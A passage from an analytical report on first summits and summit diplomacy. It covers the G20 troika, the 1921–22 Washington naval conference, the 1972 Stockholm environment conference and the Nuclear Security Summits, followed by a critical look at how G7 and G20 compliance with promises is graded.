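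The troika has restrained hosts less than its formal status suggests. Leaders formalized it in Cannes in 2011, but it has no powers and works only if the three governments want to cooperate. In 2024 its members were India, Brazil and South Africa, which had similar goals, and each built on the previous host's work. In 2025 the United States, the incoming host, boycotted South Africa's meetings. As host in 2026, it excluded South Africa, leaving only itself and Britain in the troika. The Lowy Institute warns that doing without the troika makes the G20 depend more on whoever holds the presidency.

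The troika therefore helps when successive hosts already agree, but when they disagree, the new host is free to reset the agenda. This broadly fits the third prediction about first summits, even though the G20 has had the same members for most of its history. The Stimson Center's *G20 2026* suggests that the reset is less complete below the level of leaders. It describes a plan to centre the year's work on finance ministers and central banks, with the leaders' summit as a symbolic finish. Finance officials have met since 1999 and have bodies such as the Financial Stability Board to support them.

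Some of South Africa's priorities may also continue under other names. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that debt and critical minerals mattered to both presidencies, and energy ministers meeting in Houston agreed on a text about mineral supply chains. That agreement is poor evidence of South African influence, because Washington had its own reasons for wanting secure mineral supplies.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and can invite South Africa back without asking Washington, just as Ford could invite Canada without asking Giscard. By then, however, the troika will consist of the United States, Britain and South Korea, the host for 2028. South Africa will have lost the one year in which a former host is supposed to help its successor continue the work.

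## First summits on the environment and on arms control

The G7 and G20 brought together much the same governments every year to discuss varying subjects, while other first summits addressed a single problem. The United States hosted one on naval weapons in Washington in 1921, Sweden hosted one on the environment in Stockholm in 1972, and President Barack Obama began a series on nuclear terrorism in 2010. For each, it is useful to ask why that country was the host, whom it invited, what it kept off the agenda, what the participants agreed and how much of that agreement was still in place ten years later.

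### Washington, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. On 8 July 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, informally asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would attend a conference on limiting armaments. A British proposal for a conference on the Pacific and the Far East arrived the same day, according to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*. Hughes added the Pacific and the Far East to the agenda of the American conference and kept it in the United States.

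Britain still wanted to settle the Pacific questions beforehand. It proposed a preliminary conference in London, then a smaller meeting with the Americans and Japanese at Bar Harbor, in Maine. Hughes refused both, and Britain gave up on a prior meeting on 2 August. Britain had warned that its prime minister, David Lloyd George, could not attend a conference with such a wide agenda, and he stayed at home.

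Japan was willing to discuss armaments but wary of the wider talks, and it asked what they would cover. Hughes replied that it should accept the whole invitation and that governments could settle the exact agenda later. Japan accepted on 26 July but asked the Americans to leave out "accomplished facts", which The Spectator (1921) took to mean awkward subjects such as the Pacific island of Yap and foreign access to trade in China. The Spectator reported that the American draft agenda of September included China's territorial integrity, foreign concessions and railways. By then Japan could not have withdrawn without being blamed for wrecking a disarmament conference.

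In his opening speech to the Conference on the Limitation of Armament, Hughes explained that he had limited the naval talks to the five main victors of the war, including the United States, because they controlled most of the world's armaments (Harding and Hughes, 1921). He had also invited China to the talks on the Far East and, once the other four powers consented, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal. Spain asked to attend but was refused. China objected unsuccessfully to the distinction between the two classes of guest.

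Hughes also turned down the Far Eastern Republic, a Soviet-backed state in Siberia. He said the conference would look after Russian interests as a "moral trusteeship", according to the Waikato Times' *Russian Interests* (1921). Soviet Russia had already protested in July, when its foreign minister, Chicherin, wrote that Russia would not recognise any decision taken without it and would keep complete freedom of action.

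Hughes chaired the conference and led the American delegation. In his opening speech on 12 November, he proposed that nobody build capital ships (battleships and other very large warships) for at least ten years. The powers would abandon the ships they were building, scrap some older ones, and set the size of their fleets according to their existing strength. He then named the ships to be given up, which came to some 1.8 million tons, about 846,000 of them American, 583,000 British and 449,000 Japanese. Britain and the United States would each keep roughly 500,000 tons and Japan 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

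Hughes used his position as chair cleverly, publicly giving the delegates one detailed draft to work from before anyone could offer another. The United States proposed the largest cut for itself, which made it hard to call the plan a trick. The sacrifice was smaller than it looked, since Congress was already pressing for lower naval spending and might not have paid to finish all the ships. Hughes left the French and Italian fleets for later so that the three largest navies could settle their own figures first.

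The United States learned Japan's limits by reading its telegrams, rather than through the confidences that, in the theory of chairs, guests share with their host. Herbert Yardley ran a secret codebreaking office in New York, a forerunner of the National Security Agency (NSA). According to NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, Tokyo sent its delegation a telegram on 28 November, and Yardley's staff had translated it by 2 December. Japan had been asking for 70 tons of capital ships for every 100 American tons. The telegram authorised the delegates to accept 60 if the Americans pressed them. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later.

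The decoded telegram probably had a limited effect on the treaty. Holding Japan to 60 percent of the American fleet's tonnage instead of 70 percent made a difference of about 50,000 tons, or less than two battleships. Hughes had proposed the 60 percent figure, so he would probably have pressed for it anyway, and Tokyo had decided to give way to avoid a clash with the United States. Hughes did learn from the telegram that he could refuse a compromise without losing the treaty. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls the decoded messages "of mixed importance", because some came too late and repeated what newspapers had already printed. Still, Yardley's office got many of its messages from American telegraph companies, so holding the conference in Washington probably helped its work.

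The five powers signed a treaty on 6 February 1922 that set the 5:5:3 ratio, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and also covered aircraft carriers. In return for its lower ratio, Japan got restrictions on new fortifications and naval bases in the central Pacific. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* attributes the agreement to the United States, Britain and Japan having temporarily resolved their political differences.

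Governments could check the treaty fairly easily because battleships are few, large and hard to hide. But it set no limit on the number of cruisers, and the rivalry moved to them. At a conference in London in 1930, Japanese admirals wanted 70 percent in heavy cruisers to make up for the 60 percent they resented in battleships. The treaty was still in force after ten years, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended in 1936. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes the conference as only a truce in the competition for the Pacific.

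Russia's threat did not affect the naval limits, because Russia had no fleet that could undermine them. This fits the second prediction about first summits, that leaving out a state does little harm if the agreement can work without its cooperation.

### Stockholm, 1972

Sweden had much less control over its conference, largely by choice. In December 1967 its delegation proposed that the United Nations hold a conference on the human environment. The country was neutral in the Cold War and saw cross-border pollution as an issue on which East and West could cooperate, according to Dialogue Earth's *Stockholm 1972*. Sweden also hoped that the subject would make the UN more important. Inviting only friendly countries would not have served either purpose.

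*Stockholm and the Birth of Environmental Diplomacy (Chasek, 2020)* recounts the reactions to the proposed conference. The Soviet Union and the United States supported it, while Britain and France saw no great need for it and worried that former colonies would use it to ask for money. Many developing countries suspected that rich countries would use the environment as an excuse to hold back their growth. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, approved the conference in December 1968 and in May 1969 accepted Sweden's offer to host it. The Assembly kept the final decision for itself, so anything agreed in Stockholm would be a recommendation.

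UN Secretary-General U Thant put Maurice Strong, a Canadian businessman who ran his country's aid agency, in charge of the preparations. Strong commissioned a report on the state of the world's environment, had diplomats start early on a plan of action, and chose a few problems, such as sea pollution, on which governments could act by the time they met. An international official therefore did most of the work that a host's civil servants do before a first summit.

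The first serious dispute was over whether East Germany, which did not belong to the UN, could attend. Western countries insisted on the "Vienna formula", which admitted only members of the UN or one of its specialised agencies. This let in West Germany, which belonged to some of the agencies, but not East Germany, which belonged to none. The Soviet Union argued that every country should come because pollution crosses borders. The United States, Britain and France replied that a seat would give East Germany international legitimacy, which might hinder talks between the two German states, according to *Conference in jeopardy*, a December 1971 newspaper report on Papers Past. The three countries had offered to let East Germany send experts as observers, but the Soviet Union had refused.

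The General Assembly voted that month to keep the Vienna formula, and the Soviet Union and most of its allies boycotted the conference. Sweden, the host, could not have prevented the boycott by issuing its own invitation. The boycott did limited damage, partly because several of the absent states had already taken part in the preparations and still had seats in the General Assembly, which would decide what to do with the results.

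A boycott by developing countries would have been much worse, and for a time it looked possible. Their governments argued that rich countries had caused most of the pollution and that poverty was the more urgent problem. In June 1971, 27 experts met in Founex, Switzerland, to discuss how poor countries could protect the environment without giving up growth. Their report gave both sides a common way to discuss the subject and introduced many of the ideas behind what people now call sustainable development.

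African governments prepared a joint position for the Stockholm conference on the environment in Dakar in April 1972. According to an American intelligence note, now declassified and held by the National Security Archive, they also saw the conference as a forum for trade and other economic questions. In Stockholm, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, asked whether poverty and need were not "the greatest polluters". She and her host, Olof Palme, were the only heads of government who attended.

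Developing countries got much of what they wanted. The declaration included principles that environmental policies should not harm their development and that rich countries should pay for environmental protection on top of existing aid. The Soviet Union, which had also threatened to stay away, got nothing. Developing countries made up most of the UN's membership, so the conference would have meant little without them. Their demands could also be met by adding to the text, whereas seating East Germany would have required the Western powers to give up their position in a far larger dispute.

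Of the UN's 132 members, 113 came. They agreed on the declaration, five resolutions and an action plan of 109 recommendations. Nobody had worked out what the recommendations would cost, and most encouraged action without requiring anything specific.

The lasting result was the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which the General Assembly set up in December 1972 with Strong as its first head. It had a small secretariat, a governing council of 58 countries and a voluntary fund expected to reach US$20 million a year, according to Resources' *Stockholm the Morning After*. The hardest question was its location. Most rich countries preferred Geneva, where other UN agencies had offices, while developing countries wanted the first UN headquarters outside the industrialised world. India withdrew its own bid in favour of Kenya's, and many rich countries abstained rather than endanger the whole arrangement.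 UNEP has been based in Nairobi ever since.

Ten years later, UNEP was operating, as were several treaties from the early 1970s, including those on dumping waste at sea, endangered species and world heritage sites. The conference had called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, and the International Whaling Commission voted for a halt in 1982. Chasek argues that many global environmental treaties would not exist without Stockholm, which seems too strong a claim for the treaties of the 1970s. The wetlands treaty was already complete, and governments negotiated several others outside the conference, which mainly gave those treaties publicity and a deadline. The claim is much more convincing for UNEP, since no other meeting was about to create it.

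### The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–16

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, Obama promised a summit on keeping plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials used to make nuclear bombs, away from terrorists. The United States had helped other countries remove or guard such material since the Soviet Union broke up. American officials thought the remaining work, such as closing reactors and changing established technology, needed decisions by leaders.

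Laura Holgate, the American sherpa, explains in an essay in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) that nearly 200 leaders would have been too many to make progress, so the Americans chose a group varied enough for other countries to accept as representative. Forty-seven countries came to Washington in April 2010, and 53 took part at some point in the series. They included India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States did not invite Iran or North Korea.

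The Americans kept the agenda narrow by leaving disarmament, the spread of weapons and the right to nuclear energy to the forums where states already argued about them. Even so, states disputed in every round whether the summits should cover material in military programmes. South Korea, which hosted the 2012 summit, widened the agenda to radioactive sources in hospitals and industry, and to the overlap between security and safety, which the Fukushima accident had made urgent. The Netherlands hosted in 2014 and the United States again in 2016.

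Each summit adopted a predictably cautious communiqué by consensus. The more interesting results came from two kinds of promise that did not need everyone's consent. A "house gift" was a pledge by one country, such as giving up its highly enriched uranium. A "gift basket", introduced in Seoul in 2012, was a joint pledge by any group of willing countries. In the five-state example, the state at 3 could keep the common text at 6 while the states at 8 and 10 promised each other more.

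### Counting the nuclear pledges

Research and campaign groups in Washington tracked whether countries fulfilled their pledges. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported in 2011 that countries had carried out about 60 percent of their 2010 pledges within a year. In *The Nuclear Security Summit*, Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012) assessed more than 60 pledges by 30 countries and judged about 80 percent complete by February 2012. They left out the communiqué because phrases such as "as appropriate" made it impossible to say whether a country had done what it promised.

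An 80 percent rate is less impressive than it sounds because countries chose their own pledges and some had already done the work. Chile removed the last 18 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium shortly before the 2010 summit. Britain got credit for acting on a pledge to ratify a treaty against nuclear terrorism, though it had ratified the treaty the previous September. The Obama administration, which hosted the summit, promised to speed up ratification of this treaty and of an amendment to another, but two years later Congress had not passed the legislation needed for either.

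Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted more than 935 pledges across the whole series, an average of 18 per country. The count covers what countries promised or reported, not how much they completed. It relies mainly on governments' own progress reports, which varied a great deal because states had rejected a common form. They also sent each embassy its country's profile to check, which probably made the details more accurate but did not make them independent of the governments.

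The gift baskets had more mixed results. Arms Control Association (2014) found that 42 of the 53 participants had signed at least one of the 13 joint statements issued in Seoul. Cann, Davenport and Parker (2015), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, reviewed 15 joint statements and concluded that those with clear deliverables had done better than vague ones. European producers of medical isotopes had a clear target of 2015 for ending their use of highly enriched uranium, but it slipped to at least 2017.

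Physical results are better evidence, though it's not obvious the summits caused them. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that got rid of their last highly enriched uranium between December 2010 and August 2017. Five of them, including Austria, Serbia and Ghana, had never taken part in a summit, so the American removal programme was evidently working outside the summits too. Kutchesfahani and colleagues also report that only 22 countries still have weapons-usable material, down from more than 50, but the higher figure dates from long before 2010.

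It is also unclear how much the summits sped up ratification of the 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The original treaty covered material moving between countries, and the amendment extended it to domestic storage and use. The amendment needed 101 ratifications, which it reached just before the last summit. Of the 82 countries that ratified it from April 2010 onwards, 52 were not summit participants. But all but six of the 53 participants had joined by 2018, a much higher share than among other countries. The summits probably sped up ratification by their participants, while diplomats in Vienna and elsewhere probably secured the other ratifications.

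### Handing over the nuclear agenda

Russia attended the first three summits. In November 2014, months after it annexed Crimea, it announced that it would not help prepare the fourth, and it did not attend in 2016. It argued that the work belonged with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that advises states on nuclear security. Russia has more weapons-usable nuclear material than any other country, so its absence mattered more than it had in Washington in 1921.

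The leaders had already decided that the 2016 summit would be the last. Holgate puts this down to "summit fatigue". The leaders approved five action plans, for the IAEA, the UN, Interpol, and two voluntary partnerships against nuclear terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. They also created a contact group of officials to meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference and check on past promises, according to a text printed by the U.S. Government Publishing Office (2016).

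The handover partly failed. When ministers met at the IAEA in December 2016, American diplomats could not persuade them to keep up the summit practice of bringing pledges. The countries that had been most active in the summits went back to their old arguments about funding, military material and disarmament. According to Holgate, many people had expected the trouble to come from IAEA members left out of the summits. By 2018 working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised. Holgate also complains that Russia tried to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits. Russia had boycotted the last summit and so had no say in it, but it was a member of most of the bodies that took over the work.

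Funding also depended on goodwill. Voluntary contributions to the IAEA's nuclear security fund rose from €18 million in 2011 to €47.5 million in 2016, while the agency's regular budget for nuclear security, which all members must fund, rose only from €4.1 million to €5.4 million. The United States and Russia co-chaired one of the two voluntary partnerships, which stopped meeting after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

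### What survived

| | Washington, 1921–22 | Stockholm, 1972 | Nuclear summits, from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the preparations | The host | A UN official and a committee of states | The host, with other sherpas |
| Who stayed away or had no seat | Soviet Russia, Germany | The Soviet Union and most of its allies | Iran and North Korea throughout; Russia in 2016 |
| Main result | A binding treaty on battleships | A new UN body | Pledges, and support for an existing treaty |
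| Who carried it on | Only the states that signed | A permanent office | Five existing bodies and a contact group |
| After ten years | In force, but Japan resented it | Growing | No more summits; uranium still gone; few new pledges |

The naval treaty was the only one of these results that bound states to specific numbers, but it ended after 14 years, when Japan no longer thought it worth keeping. UNEP, which cannot compel any government to do anything, has existed for more than 50 years. Its weakness may have helped it survive, since states gain little by abolishing an office that imposes so few obligations on them. Survival is therefore a poor measure of value, and a treaty that stopped most battleship building for over a decade may have done more good than many organisations that still exist.

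The fourth prediction was that commitments last when a standing body oversees them or when the parties have their own interest in keeping them. Stockholm and Washington broadly fit, but the nuclear summits complicate the prediction. The IAEA was a strong standing body, yet it did not continue the practice of pledging, because its members never agreed to make pledging part of its work. Some promises also lasted without such oversight because they were hard to reverse. A country that has shipped its uranium abroad cannot easily replace it, since making more takes a large and expensive plant. The 1921 proposal was also somewhat hard to reverse, because a navy that wanted to replace a scrapped battleship had to build a new one.

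Sweden had the least control of the three hosts, and its conference produced the most durable institution, UNEP. This doesn't show that hosts should give up control, because the hosts had different aims. Sweden wanted a UN body, which only the UN could create, while Hughes wanted quick tonnage cuts from a few navies, which a conference of 113 countries would have been a bad place to discuss.

### First summits that people forget

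These three cases are well known because something came of them, so they are a biased sample. Suppose energetic hosts had run eight of ten first summits that left something lasting, and 32 of 40 that did not. They would have run 80 percent of each group, so a host's energy would not explain why some summits had lasting results. A historian who studied only the ten successful summits might still conclude that energetic hosts produce lasting results.

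The same bias affects accounts of these meetings. Organisations that a summit created celebrate its anniversaries, and groups that campaign on a subject have reason to praise summits devoted to it, but few people have a reason to write the history of a conference that produced only a resolution.

Hughes described one such failure in his opening speech in 1921. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had called a peace conference, which met at The Hague in 1899, to stop the growth of armaments. On that subject the delegates agreed only that limiting military spending was "extremely desirable" and that governments might study the possibility. A second conference at The Hague in 1907 confirmed the resolution and again recommended further study, after Germany had said that it was absolutely opposed to discussing disarmament. The arms race continued until the First World War. (The 1899 conference did better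 on settling disputes peacefully and set up a court of arbitration that still exists, so whether it failed depends on the subject.)

Comparing The Hague with Washington is more informative than studying Washington alone, because both dealt with arms limits. Hughes said the time for resolutions had passed, and he invited only four other countries to the naval talks, made a specific offer and chose weapons that others could count. This suggests his methods mattered. But the war had left the victors with huge debts and removed Germany as an obstacle, as Hughes pointed out, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the host's skill from those of better circumstances.

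The nuclear summits had a forgotten predecessor, a meeting in Moscow in April 1996 where leaders of the G7 countries and Russia discussed nuclear safety and security. Many people feared at the time that nuclear material would leak out of the former Soviet Union. Holgate's essay calls the Moscow meeting the first summit to highlight nuclear security but dates it to 1997. A page of statistics in the same publication describes the 2010 Washington meeting as the first high-level summit of its kind.

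## How far summit promises are kept

Research groups in Washington could count the nuclear summits' pledges because each country had written its own. Most summits end in a joint declaration in which every country makes the same promises, which take more work to check. Researchers at the University of Toronto have graded the G7's promises every year since 1996 and later extended the method to the G20. A first summit can't have such a long record, so the G7 and G20 offer the best evidence on whether governments do what a summit text promised.

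### How the graders work

Researchers first split the declaration into separate promises. *Compliance and the G8 Summits* (Kokotsis, 2004) defines a commitment as a specific, public, collectively agreed statement of intent that points to future action, so a sentence such as "sustainable development is a critical concern" does not count. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) reports 148 commitments from the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) reports 174 from the G20 summit in Rio.

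The group graded only 20 of the Kananaskis promises and 13 of those from Rio. It tries to choose promises that cover the breadth of the agenda and reflect the host's priorities, and it prefers measurable ones that a government could at least partly carry out within a year. The graders are scholars, students and professionals who work from public documents and press reports. Anyone, including governments, may send comments, and the group can change a score in response.

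Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. In Kananaskis, for example, leaders promised a roadmap towards markets for critical minerals that reward producers who meet agreed standards. France, Germany and Japan got −1, and the other four countries and the EU got 0. The average of about −0.38 was the lowest of the 20.

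### One average, two percentages

The group usually converts its averages with this formula:

percentage = 50 × (score + 1)

A score of −1 becomes 0 percent, 0 becomes 50 percent and +1 becomes 100 percent. The minerals promise gets 31 percent, although none of the eight members had fully kept it.

This conversion explains why accounts of the same evidence can seem to contradict each other. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored the G7's economic promises from 1975 to 1989 and found an average of about +0.31. *G8 Summits and Compliance* (Kokotsis and Daniels, 1999) describes this as roughly one-third of what leaders had promised. *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton and Cormier, 2015) reports it as 66 percent, because (0.31 + 1) / 2 is about 0.66.

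"About a third" is the better description of von Furstenberg and Daniels's finding, because a zero on their scale can mean that nothing changed. They mostly scored economic results, and they gave −1 when the result was the opposite of the one promised. If leaders promised to cut inflation from 8 percent to 5 and it stayed at 8, that would naturally score 0, and converting the score to 50 percent would give half credit for no change. On the Toronto scale, doing nothing scores −1, so half credit for a zero makes more sense.

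*AI for Global Governance*, by Rapson and Kirton, reports that governments fully kept 62 percent of their G7 promises and 54 percent of their G20 promises. Neither of the earlier percentages measures this share.

Sometimes the two kinds of percentage appear side by side. A table in Kirton and Cormier's paper lists compliance as 35.0 for the 2002 summit, which is a raw score, and 81.5 for 2003, which is a converted one. The converted score for 2002 is 67.5, so compliance rose by 14 points, not 46.

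Politicians have good reason to prefer the converted figure. Angela Merkel, who hosted the G7 in 2015, said that it had "a compliance rate of about 80%, according to the University of Toronto" (reprinted in Beard, Glisch and colleagues, *2016 Ise-Shima G7 Interim Compliance Report*, 2017).

### The record since 1975

| Promises graded | Average score | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| 209 economic and energy promises by the G7, 1975–89 | +0.31 | 66% |
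| 83 G7 promises on environment, debt and aid to Russia, 1988–95 (United States and Canada only) | +0.43 | 72% |
| 425 promises by the G7 and G8, 1983–2013 | +0.50 | 75% |
| 13 promises from the G20 in Rio, 2024 | +0.40 | 70% |
| 20 promises from the G7 in Kananaskis, 2025 | +0.61 | 80% |

Kirton and Cormier treat the rising G7 averages as a real improvement, but Ella Kokotsis and Daniels, who did much of the earlier work, warn against comparing the first two rows. Von Furstenberg and Daniels used every value between −1 and +1. The second study, led by Kokotsis, used only three values and covered different subjects and only two countries.

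G7 scores fell from 96 percent for the 2023 Hiroshima summit to 92 percent for the 2024 Apulia summit and 80 percent for Kananaskis. The G20's score of 70 percent for Rio is close to its long-run average of 71 percent.

Scores differ a good deal by subject. In the earliest study, trade scored +0.73 and energy +0.66, while exchange rates scored −0.70, a figure based on only two scores. In the 1988–95 study, aid to Russia scored +0.81 and biodiversity −0.13.

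Differences between countries are harder to interpret. In the earliest study, Britain scored highest at +0.41 and France lowest at +0.24, but each average rested on fewer than 30 scores, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Britain and Canada have stayed near the top since, and their lead in the 1983–2013 data looks real, at 83 and 82 percent against 63 for Italy and 62 for Russia.

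### What predicts delivery

Several small studies, which Kirton and Cormier summarise, looked for features of promises that go with better compliance. Among 42 promises on finance and development, the features most linked to compliance were a timetable and a prominent place in the text. Among about 30 promises on health, compliance was higher when a promise set a one-year deadline or named the World Health Organization, the main organisation in the field, and lower when it named some other organisation. Each study covered so few promises that a handful of unusual cases could change the result.

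In Kirton and Cormier's own models, follow-up meetings of the responsible ministers made no difference to compliance by themselves, but they helped when the G7 also had an accountability mechanism, meaning a formal process for checking past promises. The G7 set up a working group for this in 2009, which publishes a full report every three years, according to ADBI, the Asian Development Bank's research institute. With the mechanism in place, ministers' meetings raised the chance of compliance by two or three percentage points. For sustainable development the estimate was 25 points, but Kirton and Cormier acknowledge that the statistical evidence for it was weak.

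Kokotsis and Daniels point to the departments that carry out the promises. Finance ministries, which handled debt relief and aid to Russia, had established procedures and close ties to bodies such as the IMF. Environment departments were newer and had less of a process for following up leaders' promises. Officials in Ottawa and Washington confirmed this explanation in interviews. It also fits the fourth prediction about first summits, that promises last when a standing body carries them.

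The largest test of wording is Kirton and Rapson's *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, which examined eight features using 5,407 grades on 277 G20 promises from 2008 to 2018.

| Feature | Difference in compliance |
|---|---|
| Strong verbs such as "pledge", compared with weak ones such as "support" | +12.3% |
| No mention of developing countries | +9.5% |
| A ministers' meeting on the same subject | +4.4% |
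| Ten more promises on the same subject | +2.6% |
| A specific date | −15.1% |
| Total number of promises at the summit | Compliance falls up to 236 promises, then rises |
| Number of official documents | Compliance falls up to six documents, then rises |
| Number of words in the documents | No effect |

Kirton and Rapson think only strong verbs and ministers' meetings plausibly improve compliance, and they are cautious even about these. Leaders may use stronger verbs for things they already intend to do.

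The negative result for dates most likely differs from the finding about one-year deadlines because most dates are further off. Graders check compliance after one year, when a government with a promise due in 2030 may reasonably have done little. In the G7 health studies, too, longer timetables lowered compliance. A date also makes failure easier to see. Rapson and Kirton found in a later G20 model that promises mentioning a sum of money did even worse than those with a date. A host that wants a good score therefore has an awkward incentive to favor vague promises, which are easier to keep and harder to check.

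### The host's own record

A host has more say over a summit's text than anyone else, so it should find the promises easier to keep. Kirton and Cormier estimate that hosting raises a member's chance of complying by about five percentage points, which they consider small given how much control the host has. They found no reliable effect for climate promises alone.

Rapson and Kirton, with data up to 2021, put the effect of hosting at +19 percent for the G7 and +46 percent for the G20. These are probably changes in the odds, which models like theirs normally estimate. A G20 promise with a 54 percent chance of full compliance has odds of 54 to 46, or 1.17. Raising those odds by 46 percent gives 1.71, or a 63 percent chance. The same calculation raises the G7's chance from 62 to 66 percent. Hosting would therefore add about nine percentage points in the G20 and four in the G7, close to the earlier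 estimate.

Brazil did better than usual on promises from the summit it hosted. It averaged 69 percent on G20 promises from 2008 to 2018 but scored 92 percent on those from Rio, joint first with the EU. Canada's 93 percent as the Kananaskis host is weaker evidence that hosts do better, because Canada usually does well. Italy also scored 93 percent as host in 2024, but the G7 Research Group reported an average of 92 percent that year.

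None of this shows that hosting changes what a government does. A host can fill the summit text with policies it already has, and the Toronto group favours the host's priorities when it chooses which commitments to grade. The models also provide little evidence about the host's influence on other governments. Rapson and Kirton found higher compliance after summits in Britain and lower compliance after those in France and Canada, but each country has hosted too few times for its influence to be separated from the effects of events in those years.

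Climate conferences allow a different test, because emissions do not depend on a grader's judgment. Hosts often announce new targets, climate laws or ministries before the conference, but Hovi, Stankovic and Steinebach consider it unclear whether these announcements lower emissions. Their paper, *Does Hosting a COP Summit Drive Climate Mitigation?*, uses yearly data from 1995 to 2024 to compare each host with similar countries that did not host within a five-year window.

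In a difference-in-differences comparison, if a host's emissions fall by 8 percent after the conference and those of similar countries fall by 5 percent, the estimated effect of hosting is a cut of 3 percentage points. This method removes influences that affect both groups, such as a world recession. It can't fully account for why a government volunteered to host, since one already planning a climate law may be keener to do so. It is therefore still unclear whether hosting changes a country's laws or emissions.

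Research on other effects of hosting gives little reason to expect that it has a large effect on how far promises are kept. Grechyna and Ofori, in *Environmental Summits and Innovation*, found that hosts were granted about 35 percent more patents a year from the seventh to the thirteenth year after a COP, but that environmental patents hardly benefited. A climate conference should affect environmental patents first, so something else about the host countries may explain the rise. *Global-Domestic Linkages in Environmental Politics*, a dissertation, found limited evidence that developing countries gain materially from the attention that hosting brings.

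### Promising what would have happened anyway

In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the main objection to compliance scores, which is that states easily comply with agreements that require little of them. The better measure is depth, their term for how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deep agreements tempt states to cheat and so need enforcement. High compliance without enforcement may just mean that the agreement is shallow.

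Suppose a government would have cut its emissions by 10 percent without any summit. If it promises a 10 percent cut and delivers it, it scores +1, even though the summit did not change its emissions. If it promises 30 percent and manages 20, it scores 0, even though the summit may have doubled the cut.

The objection applies strongly to the G7 and G20, which cannot enforce their members' promises. Three studies are relevant to how much of the G7's record it explains.

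Von Furstenberg and Daniels compared the G7's early promises with OECD economic forecasts from about the same time, which they treated as a guide to what would have happened anyway. According to Kokotsis and Daniels, the results showed that the promises were ambitious and had some effect. This is probably the best evidence that summit promises have not all been empty. But the promises also had a lower average score than those in any other G7 study, as Downs and colleagues would expect of ambitious promises.

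Burton (2016), in *Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?*, rated the ambition of 108 promises from 2010 to 2015. The rating depended on the balance between measures that governments control, such as aid budgets, and results that they do not, such as growth. The correlation between ambition and compliance was −0.78, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Compliance was highest, at 88 percent, for the 2015 summit, which made the least ambitious promises, and lowest for the 2010 summit, which made the most ambitious ones.

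Kirton (2026), in *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, reached the opposite conclusion by judging ambition from each promise's verb. By this measure, 93 percent of the promises made at Rambouillet in 1975 were ambitious, compared with 51 percent in 1996 and 60 percent of the graded promises from 2025. The ambitious promises of 1996 scored 78 percent for compliance and the others 60 percent. The interim scores for 2025 were 78 and 35 percent.

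The 35 percent score for the weak promises cannot be a plain average. All 20 promises averaged 75 percent and the 12 ambitious ones averaged 78 percent, so the 8 weak ones must have averaged about 70 percent ((20 × 75 − 12 × 78) / 8). Kirton may have halved that to 35 percent as a penalty for low ambition. The real gap between ambitious and weak promises in 2025 was therefore probably about 8 points.

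Verbs are also a poor guide to depth. Kirton's method counts "promote" as ambitious, and it rates the Rambouillet leaders' statement that they were "determined to overcome" unemployment as highly ambitious, although the statement set no target. A government can use strong verbs about a policy it has already adopted. Burton's measure is closer to what Downs and colleagues meant by depth, but it may partly reflect that governments find it harder to deliver results they don't control.

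High scores may also depend on the subject. Compliance with G7 promises on AI has averaged 92 percent since 2018, against 78 percent for all subjects, according to the G7 Research Group. Rich countries had commercial reasons to support AI whether or not they had promised to.

### Which promises, and how strict the marking

The Toronto group does not choose promises at random, so its averages do not describe everything leaders promised. Leaving out promises that no government could begin to carry out within a year probably raises the averages. Burton also concluded that the choice of promises may affect the overall result.

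A few easy promises can raise a summit's average grade, as they did for Kananaskis. Every member got +1 for "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", which almost any government does in some form. Every member also got +1 on border management, infrastructure and investment in quantum technology. Without these four promises, the average falls from 80 percent to 75.

The graders may also be lenient because they work from public sources. Governments publicise what they have done but seldom announce what they have dropped. They also have more reason to tell the graders about an overlooked success than an overlooked failure. The group began to collect outside feedback in 2002, and the average score rose from +0.29 for that year's summit to +0.54 for the next. It then stayed between +0.47 and +0.65 for a decade, though it had varied much more before. Other things may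 have caused the rise, but Kirton and Cormier list the feedback among the reasons comparisons over time are difficult.

A second team's scores would help show how strict the grading is. A Moscow research team worked with the Toronto group on the G20 for years, and the two have published separate reports since the 2023 New Delhi summit.

Kirton and Cormier, two of the Toronto researchers, write that the data support "only a weak causal claim", because governments may have acted for reasons unrelated to the summit. Their basic model, which includes hosting, ministers' meetings and the accountability mechanism, explains less than 1 percent of the variation in compliance. Kirton and Rapson's eight features explain about 7 percent, and Rapson and Kirton's later models explain 7 to 8 percent. The rest may come from domestic politics, unknown factors or chance. A host that follows the advice about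 wording and meetings can therefore expect only a modest improvement in compliance.

### A one-year grade and a lasting promise

A compliance score covers about a year. The graders followed the Kananaskis promises from 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026, and then the next summit produced a new list of promises. A high score shows at most that governments were still acting on a promise when the next host took over.

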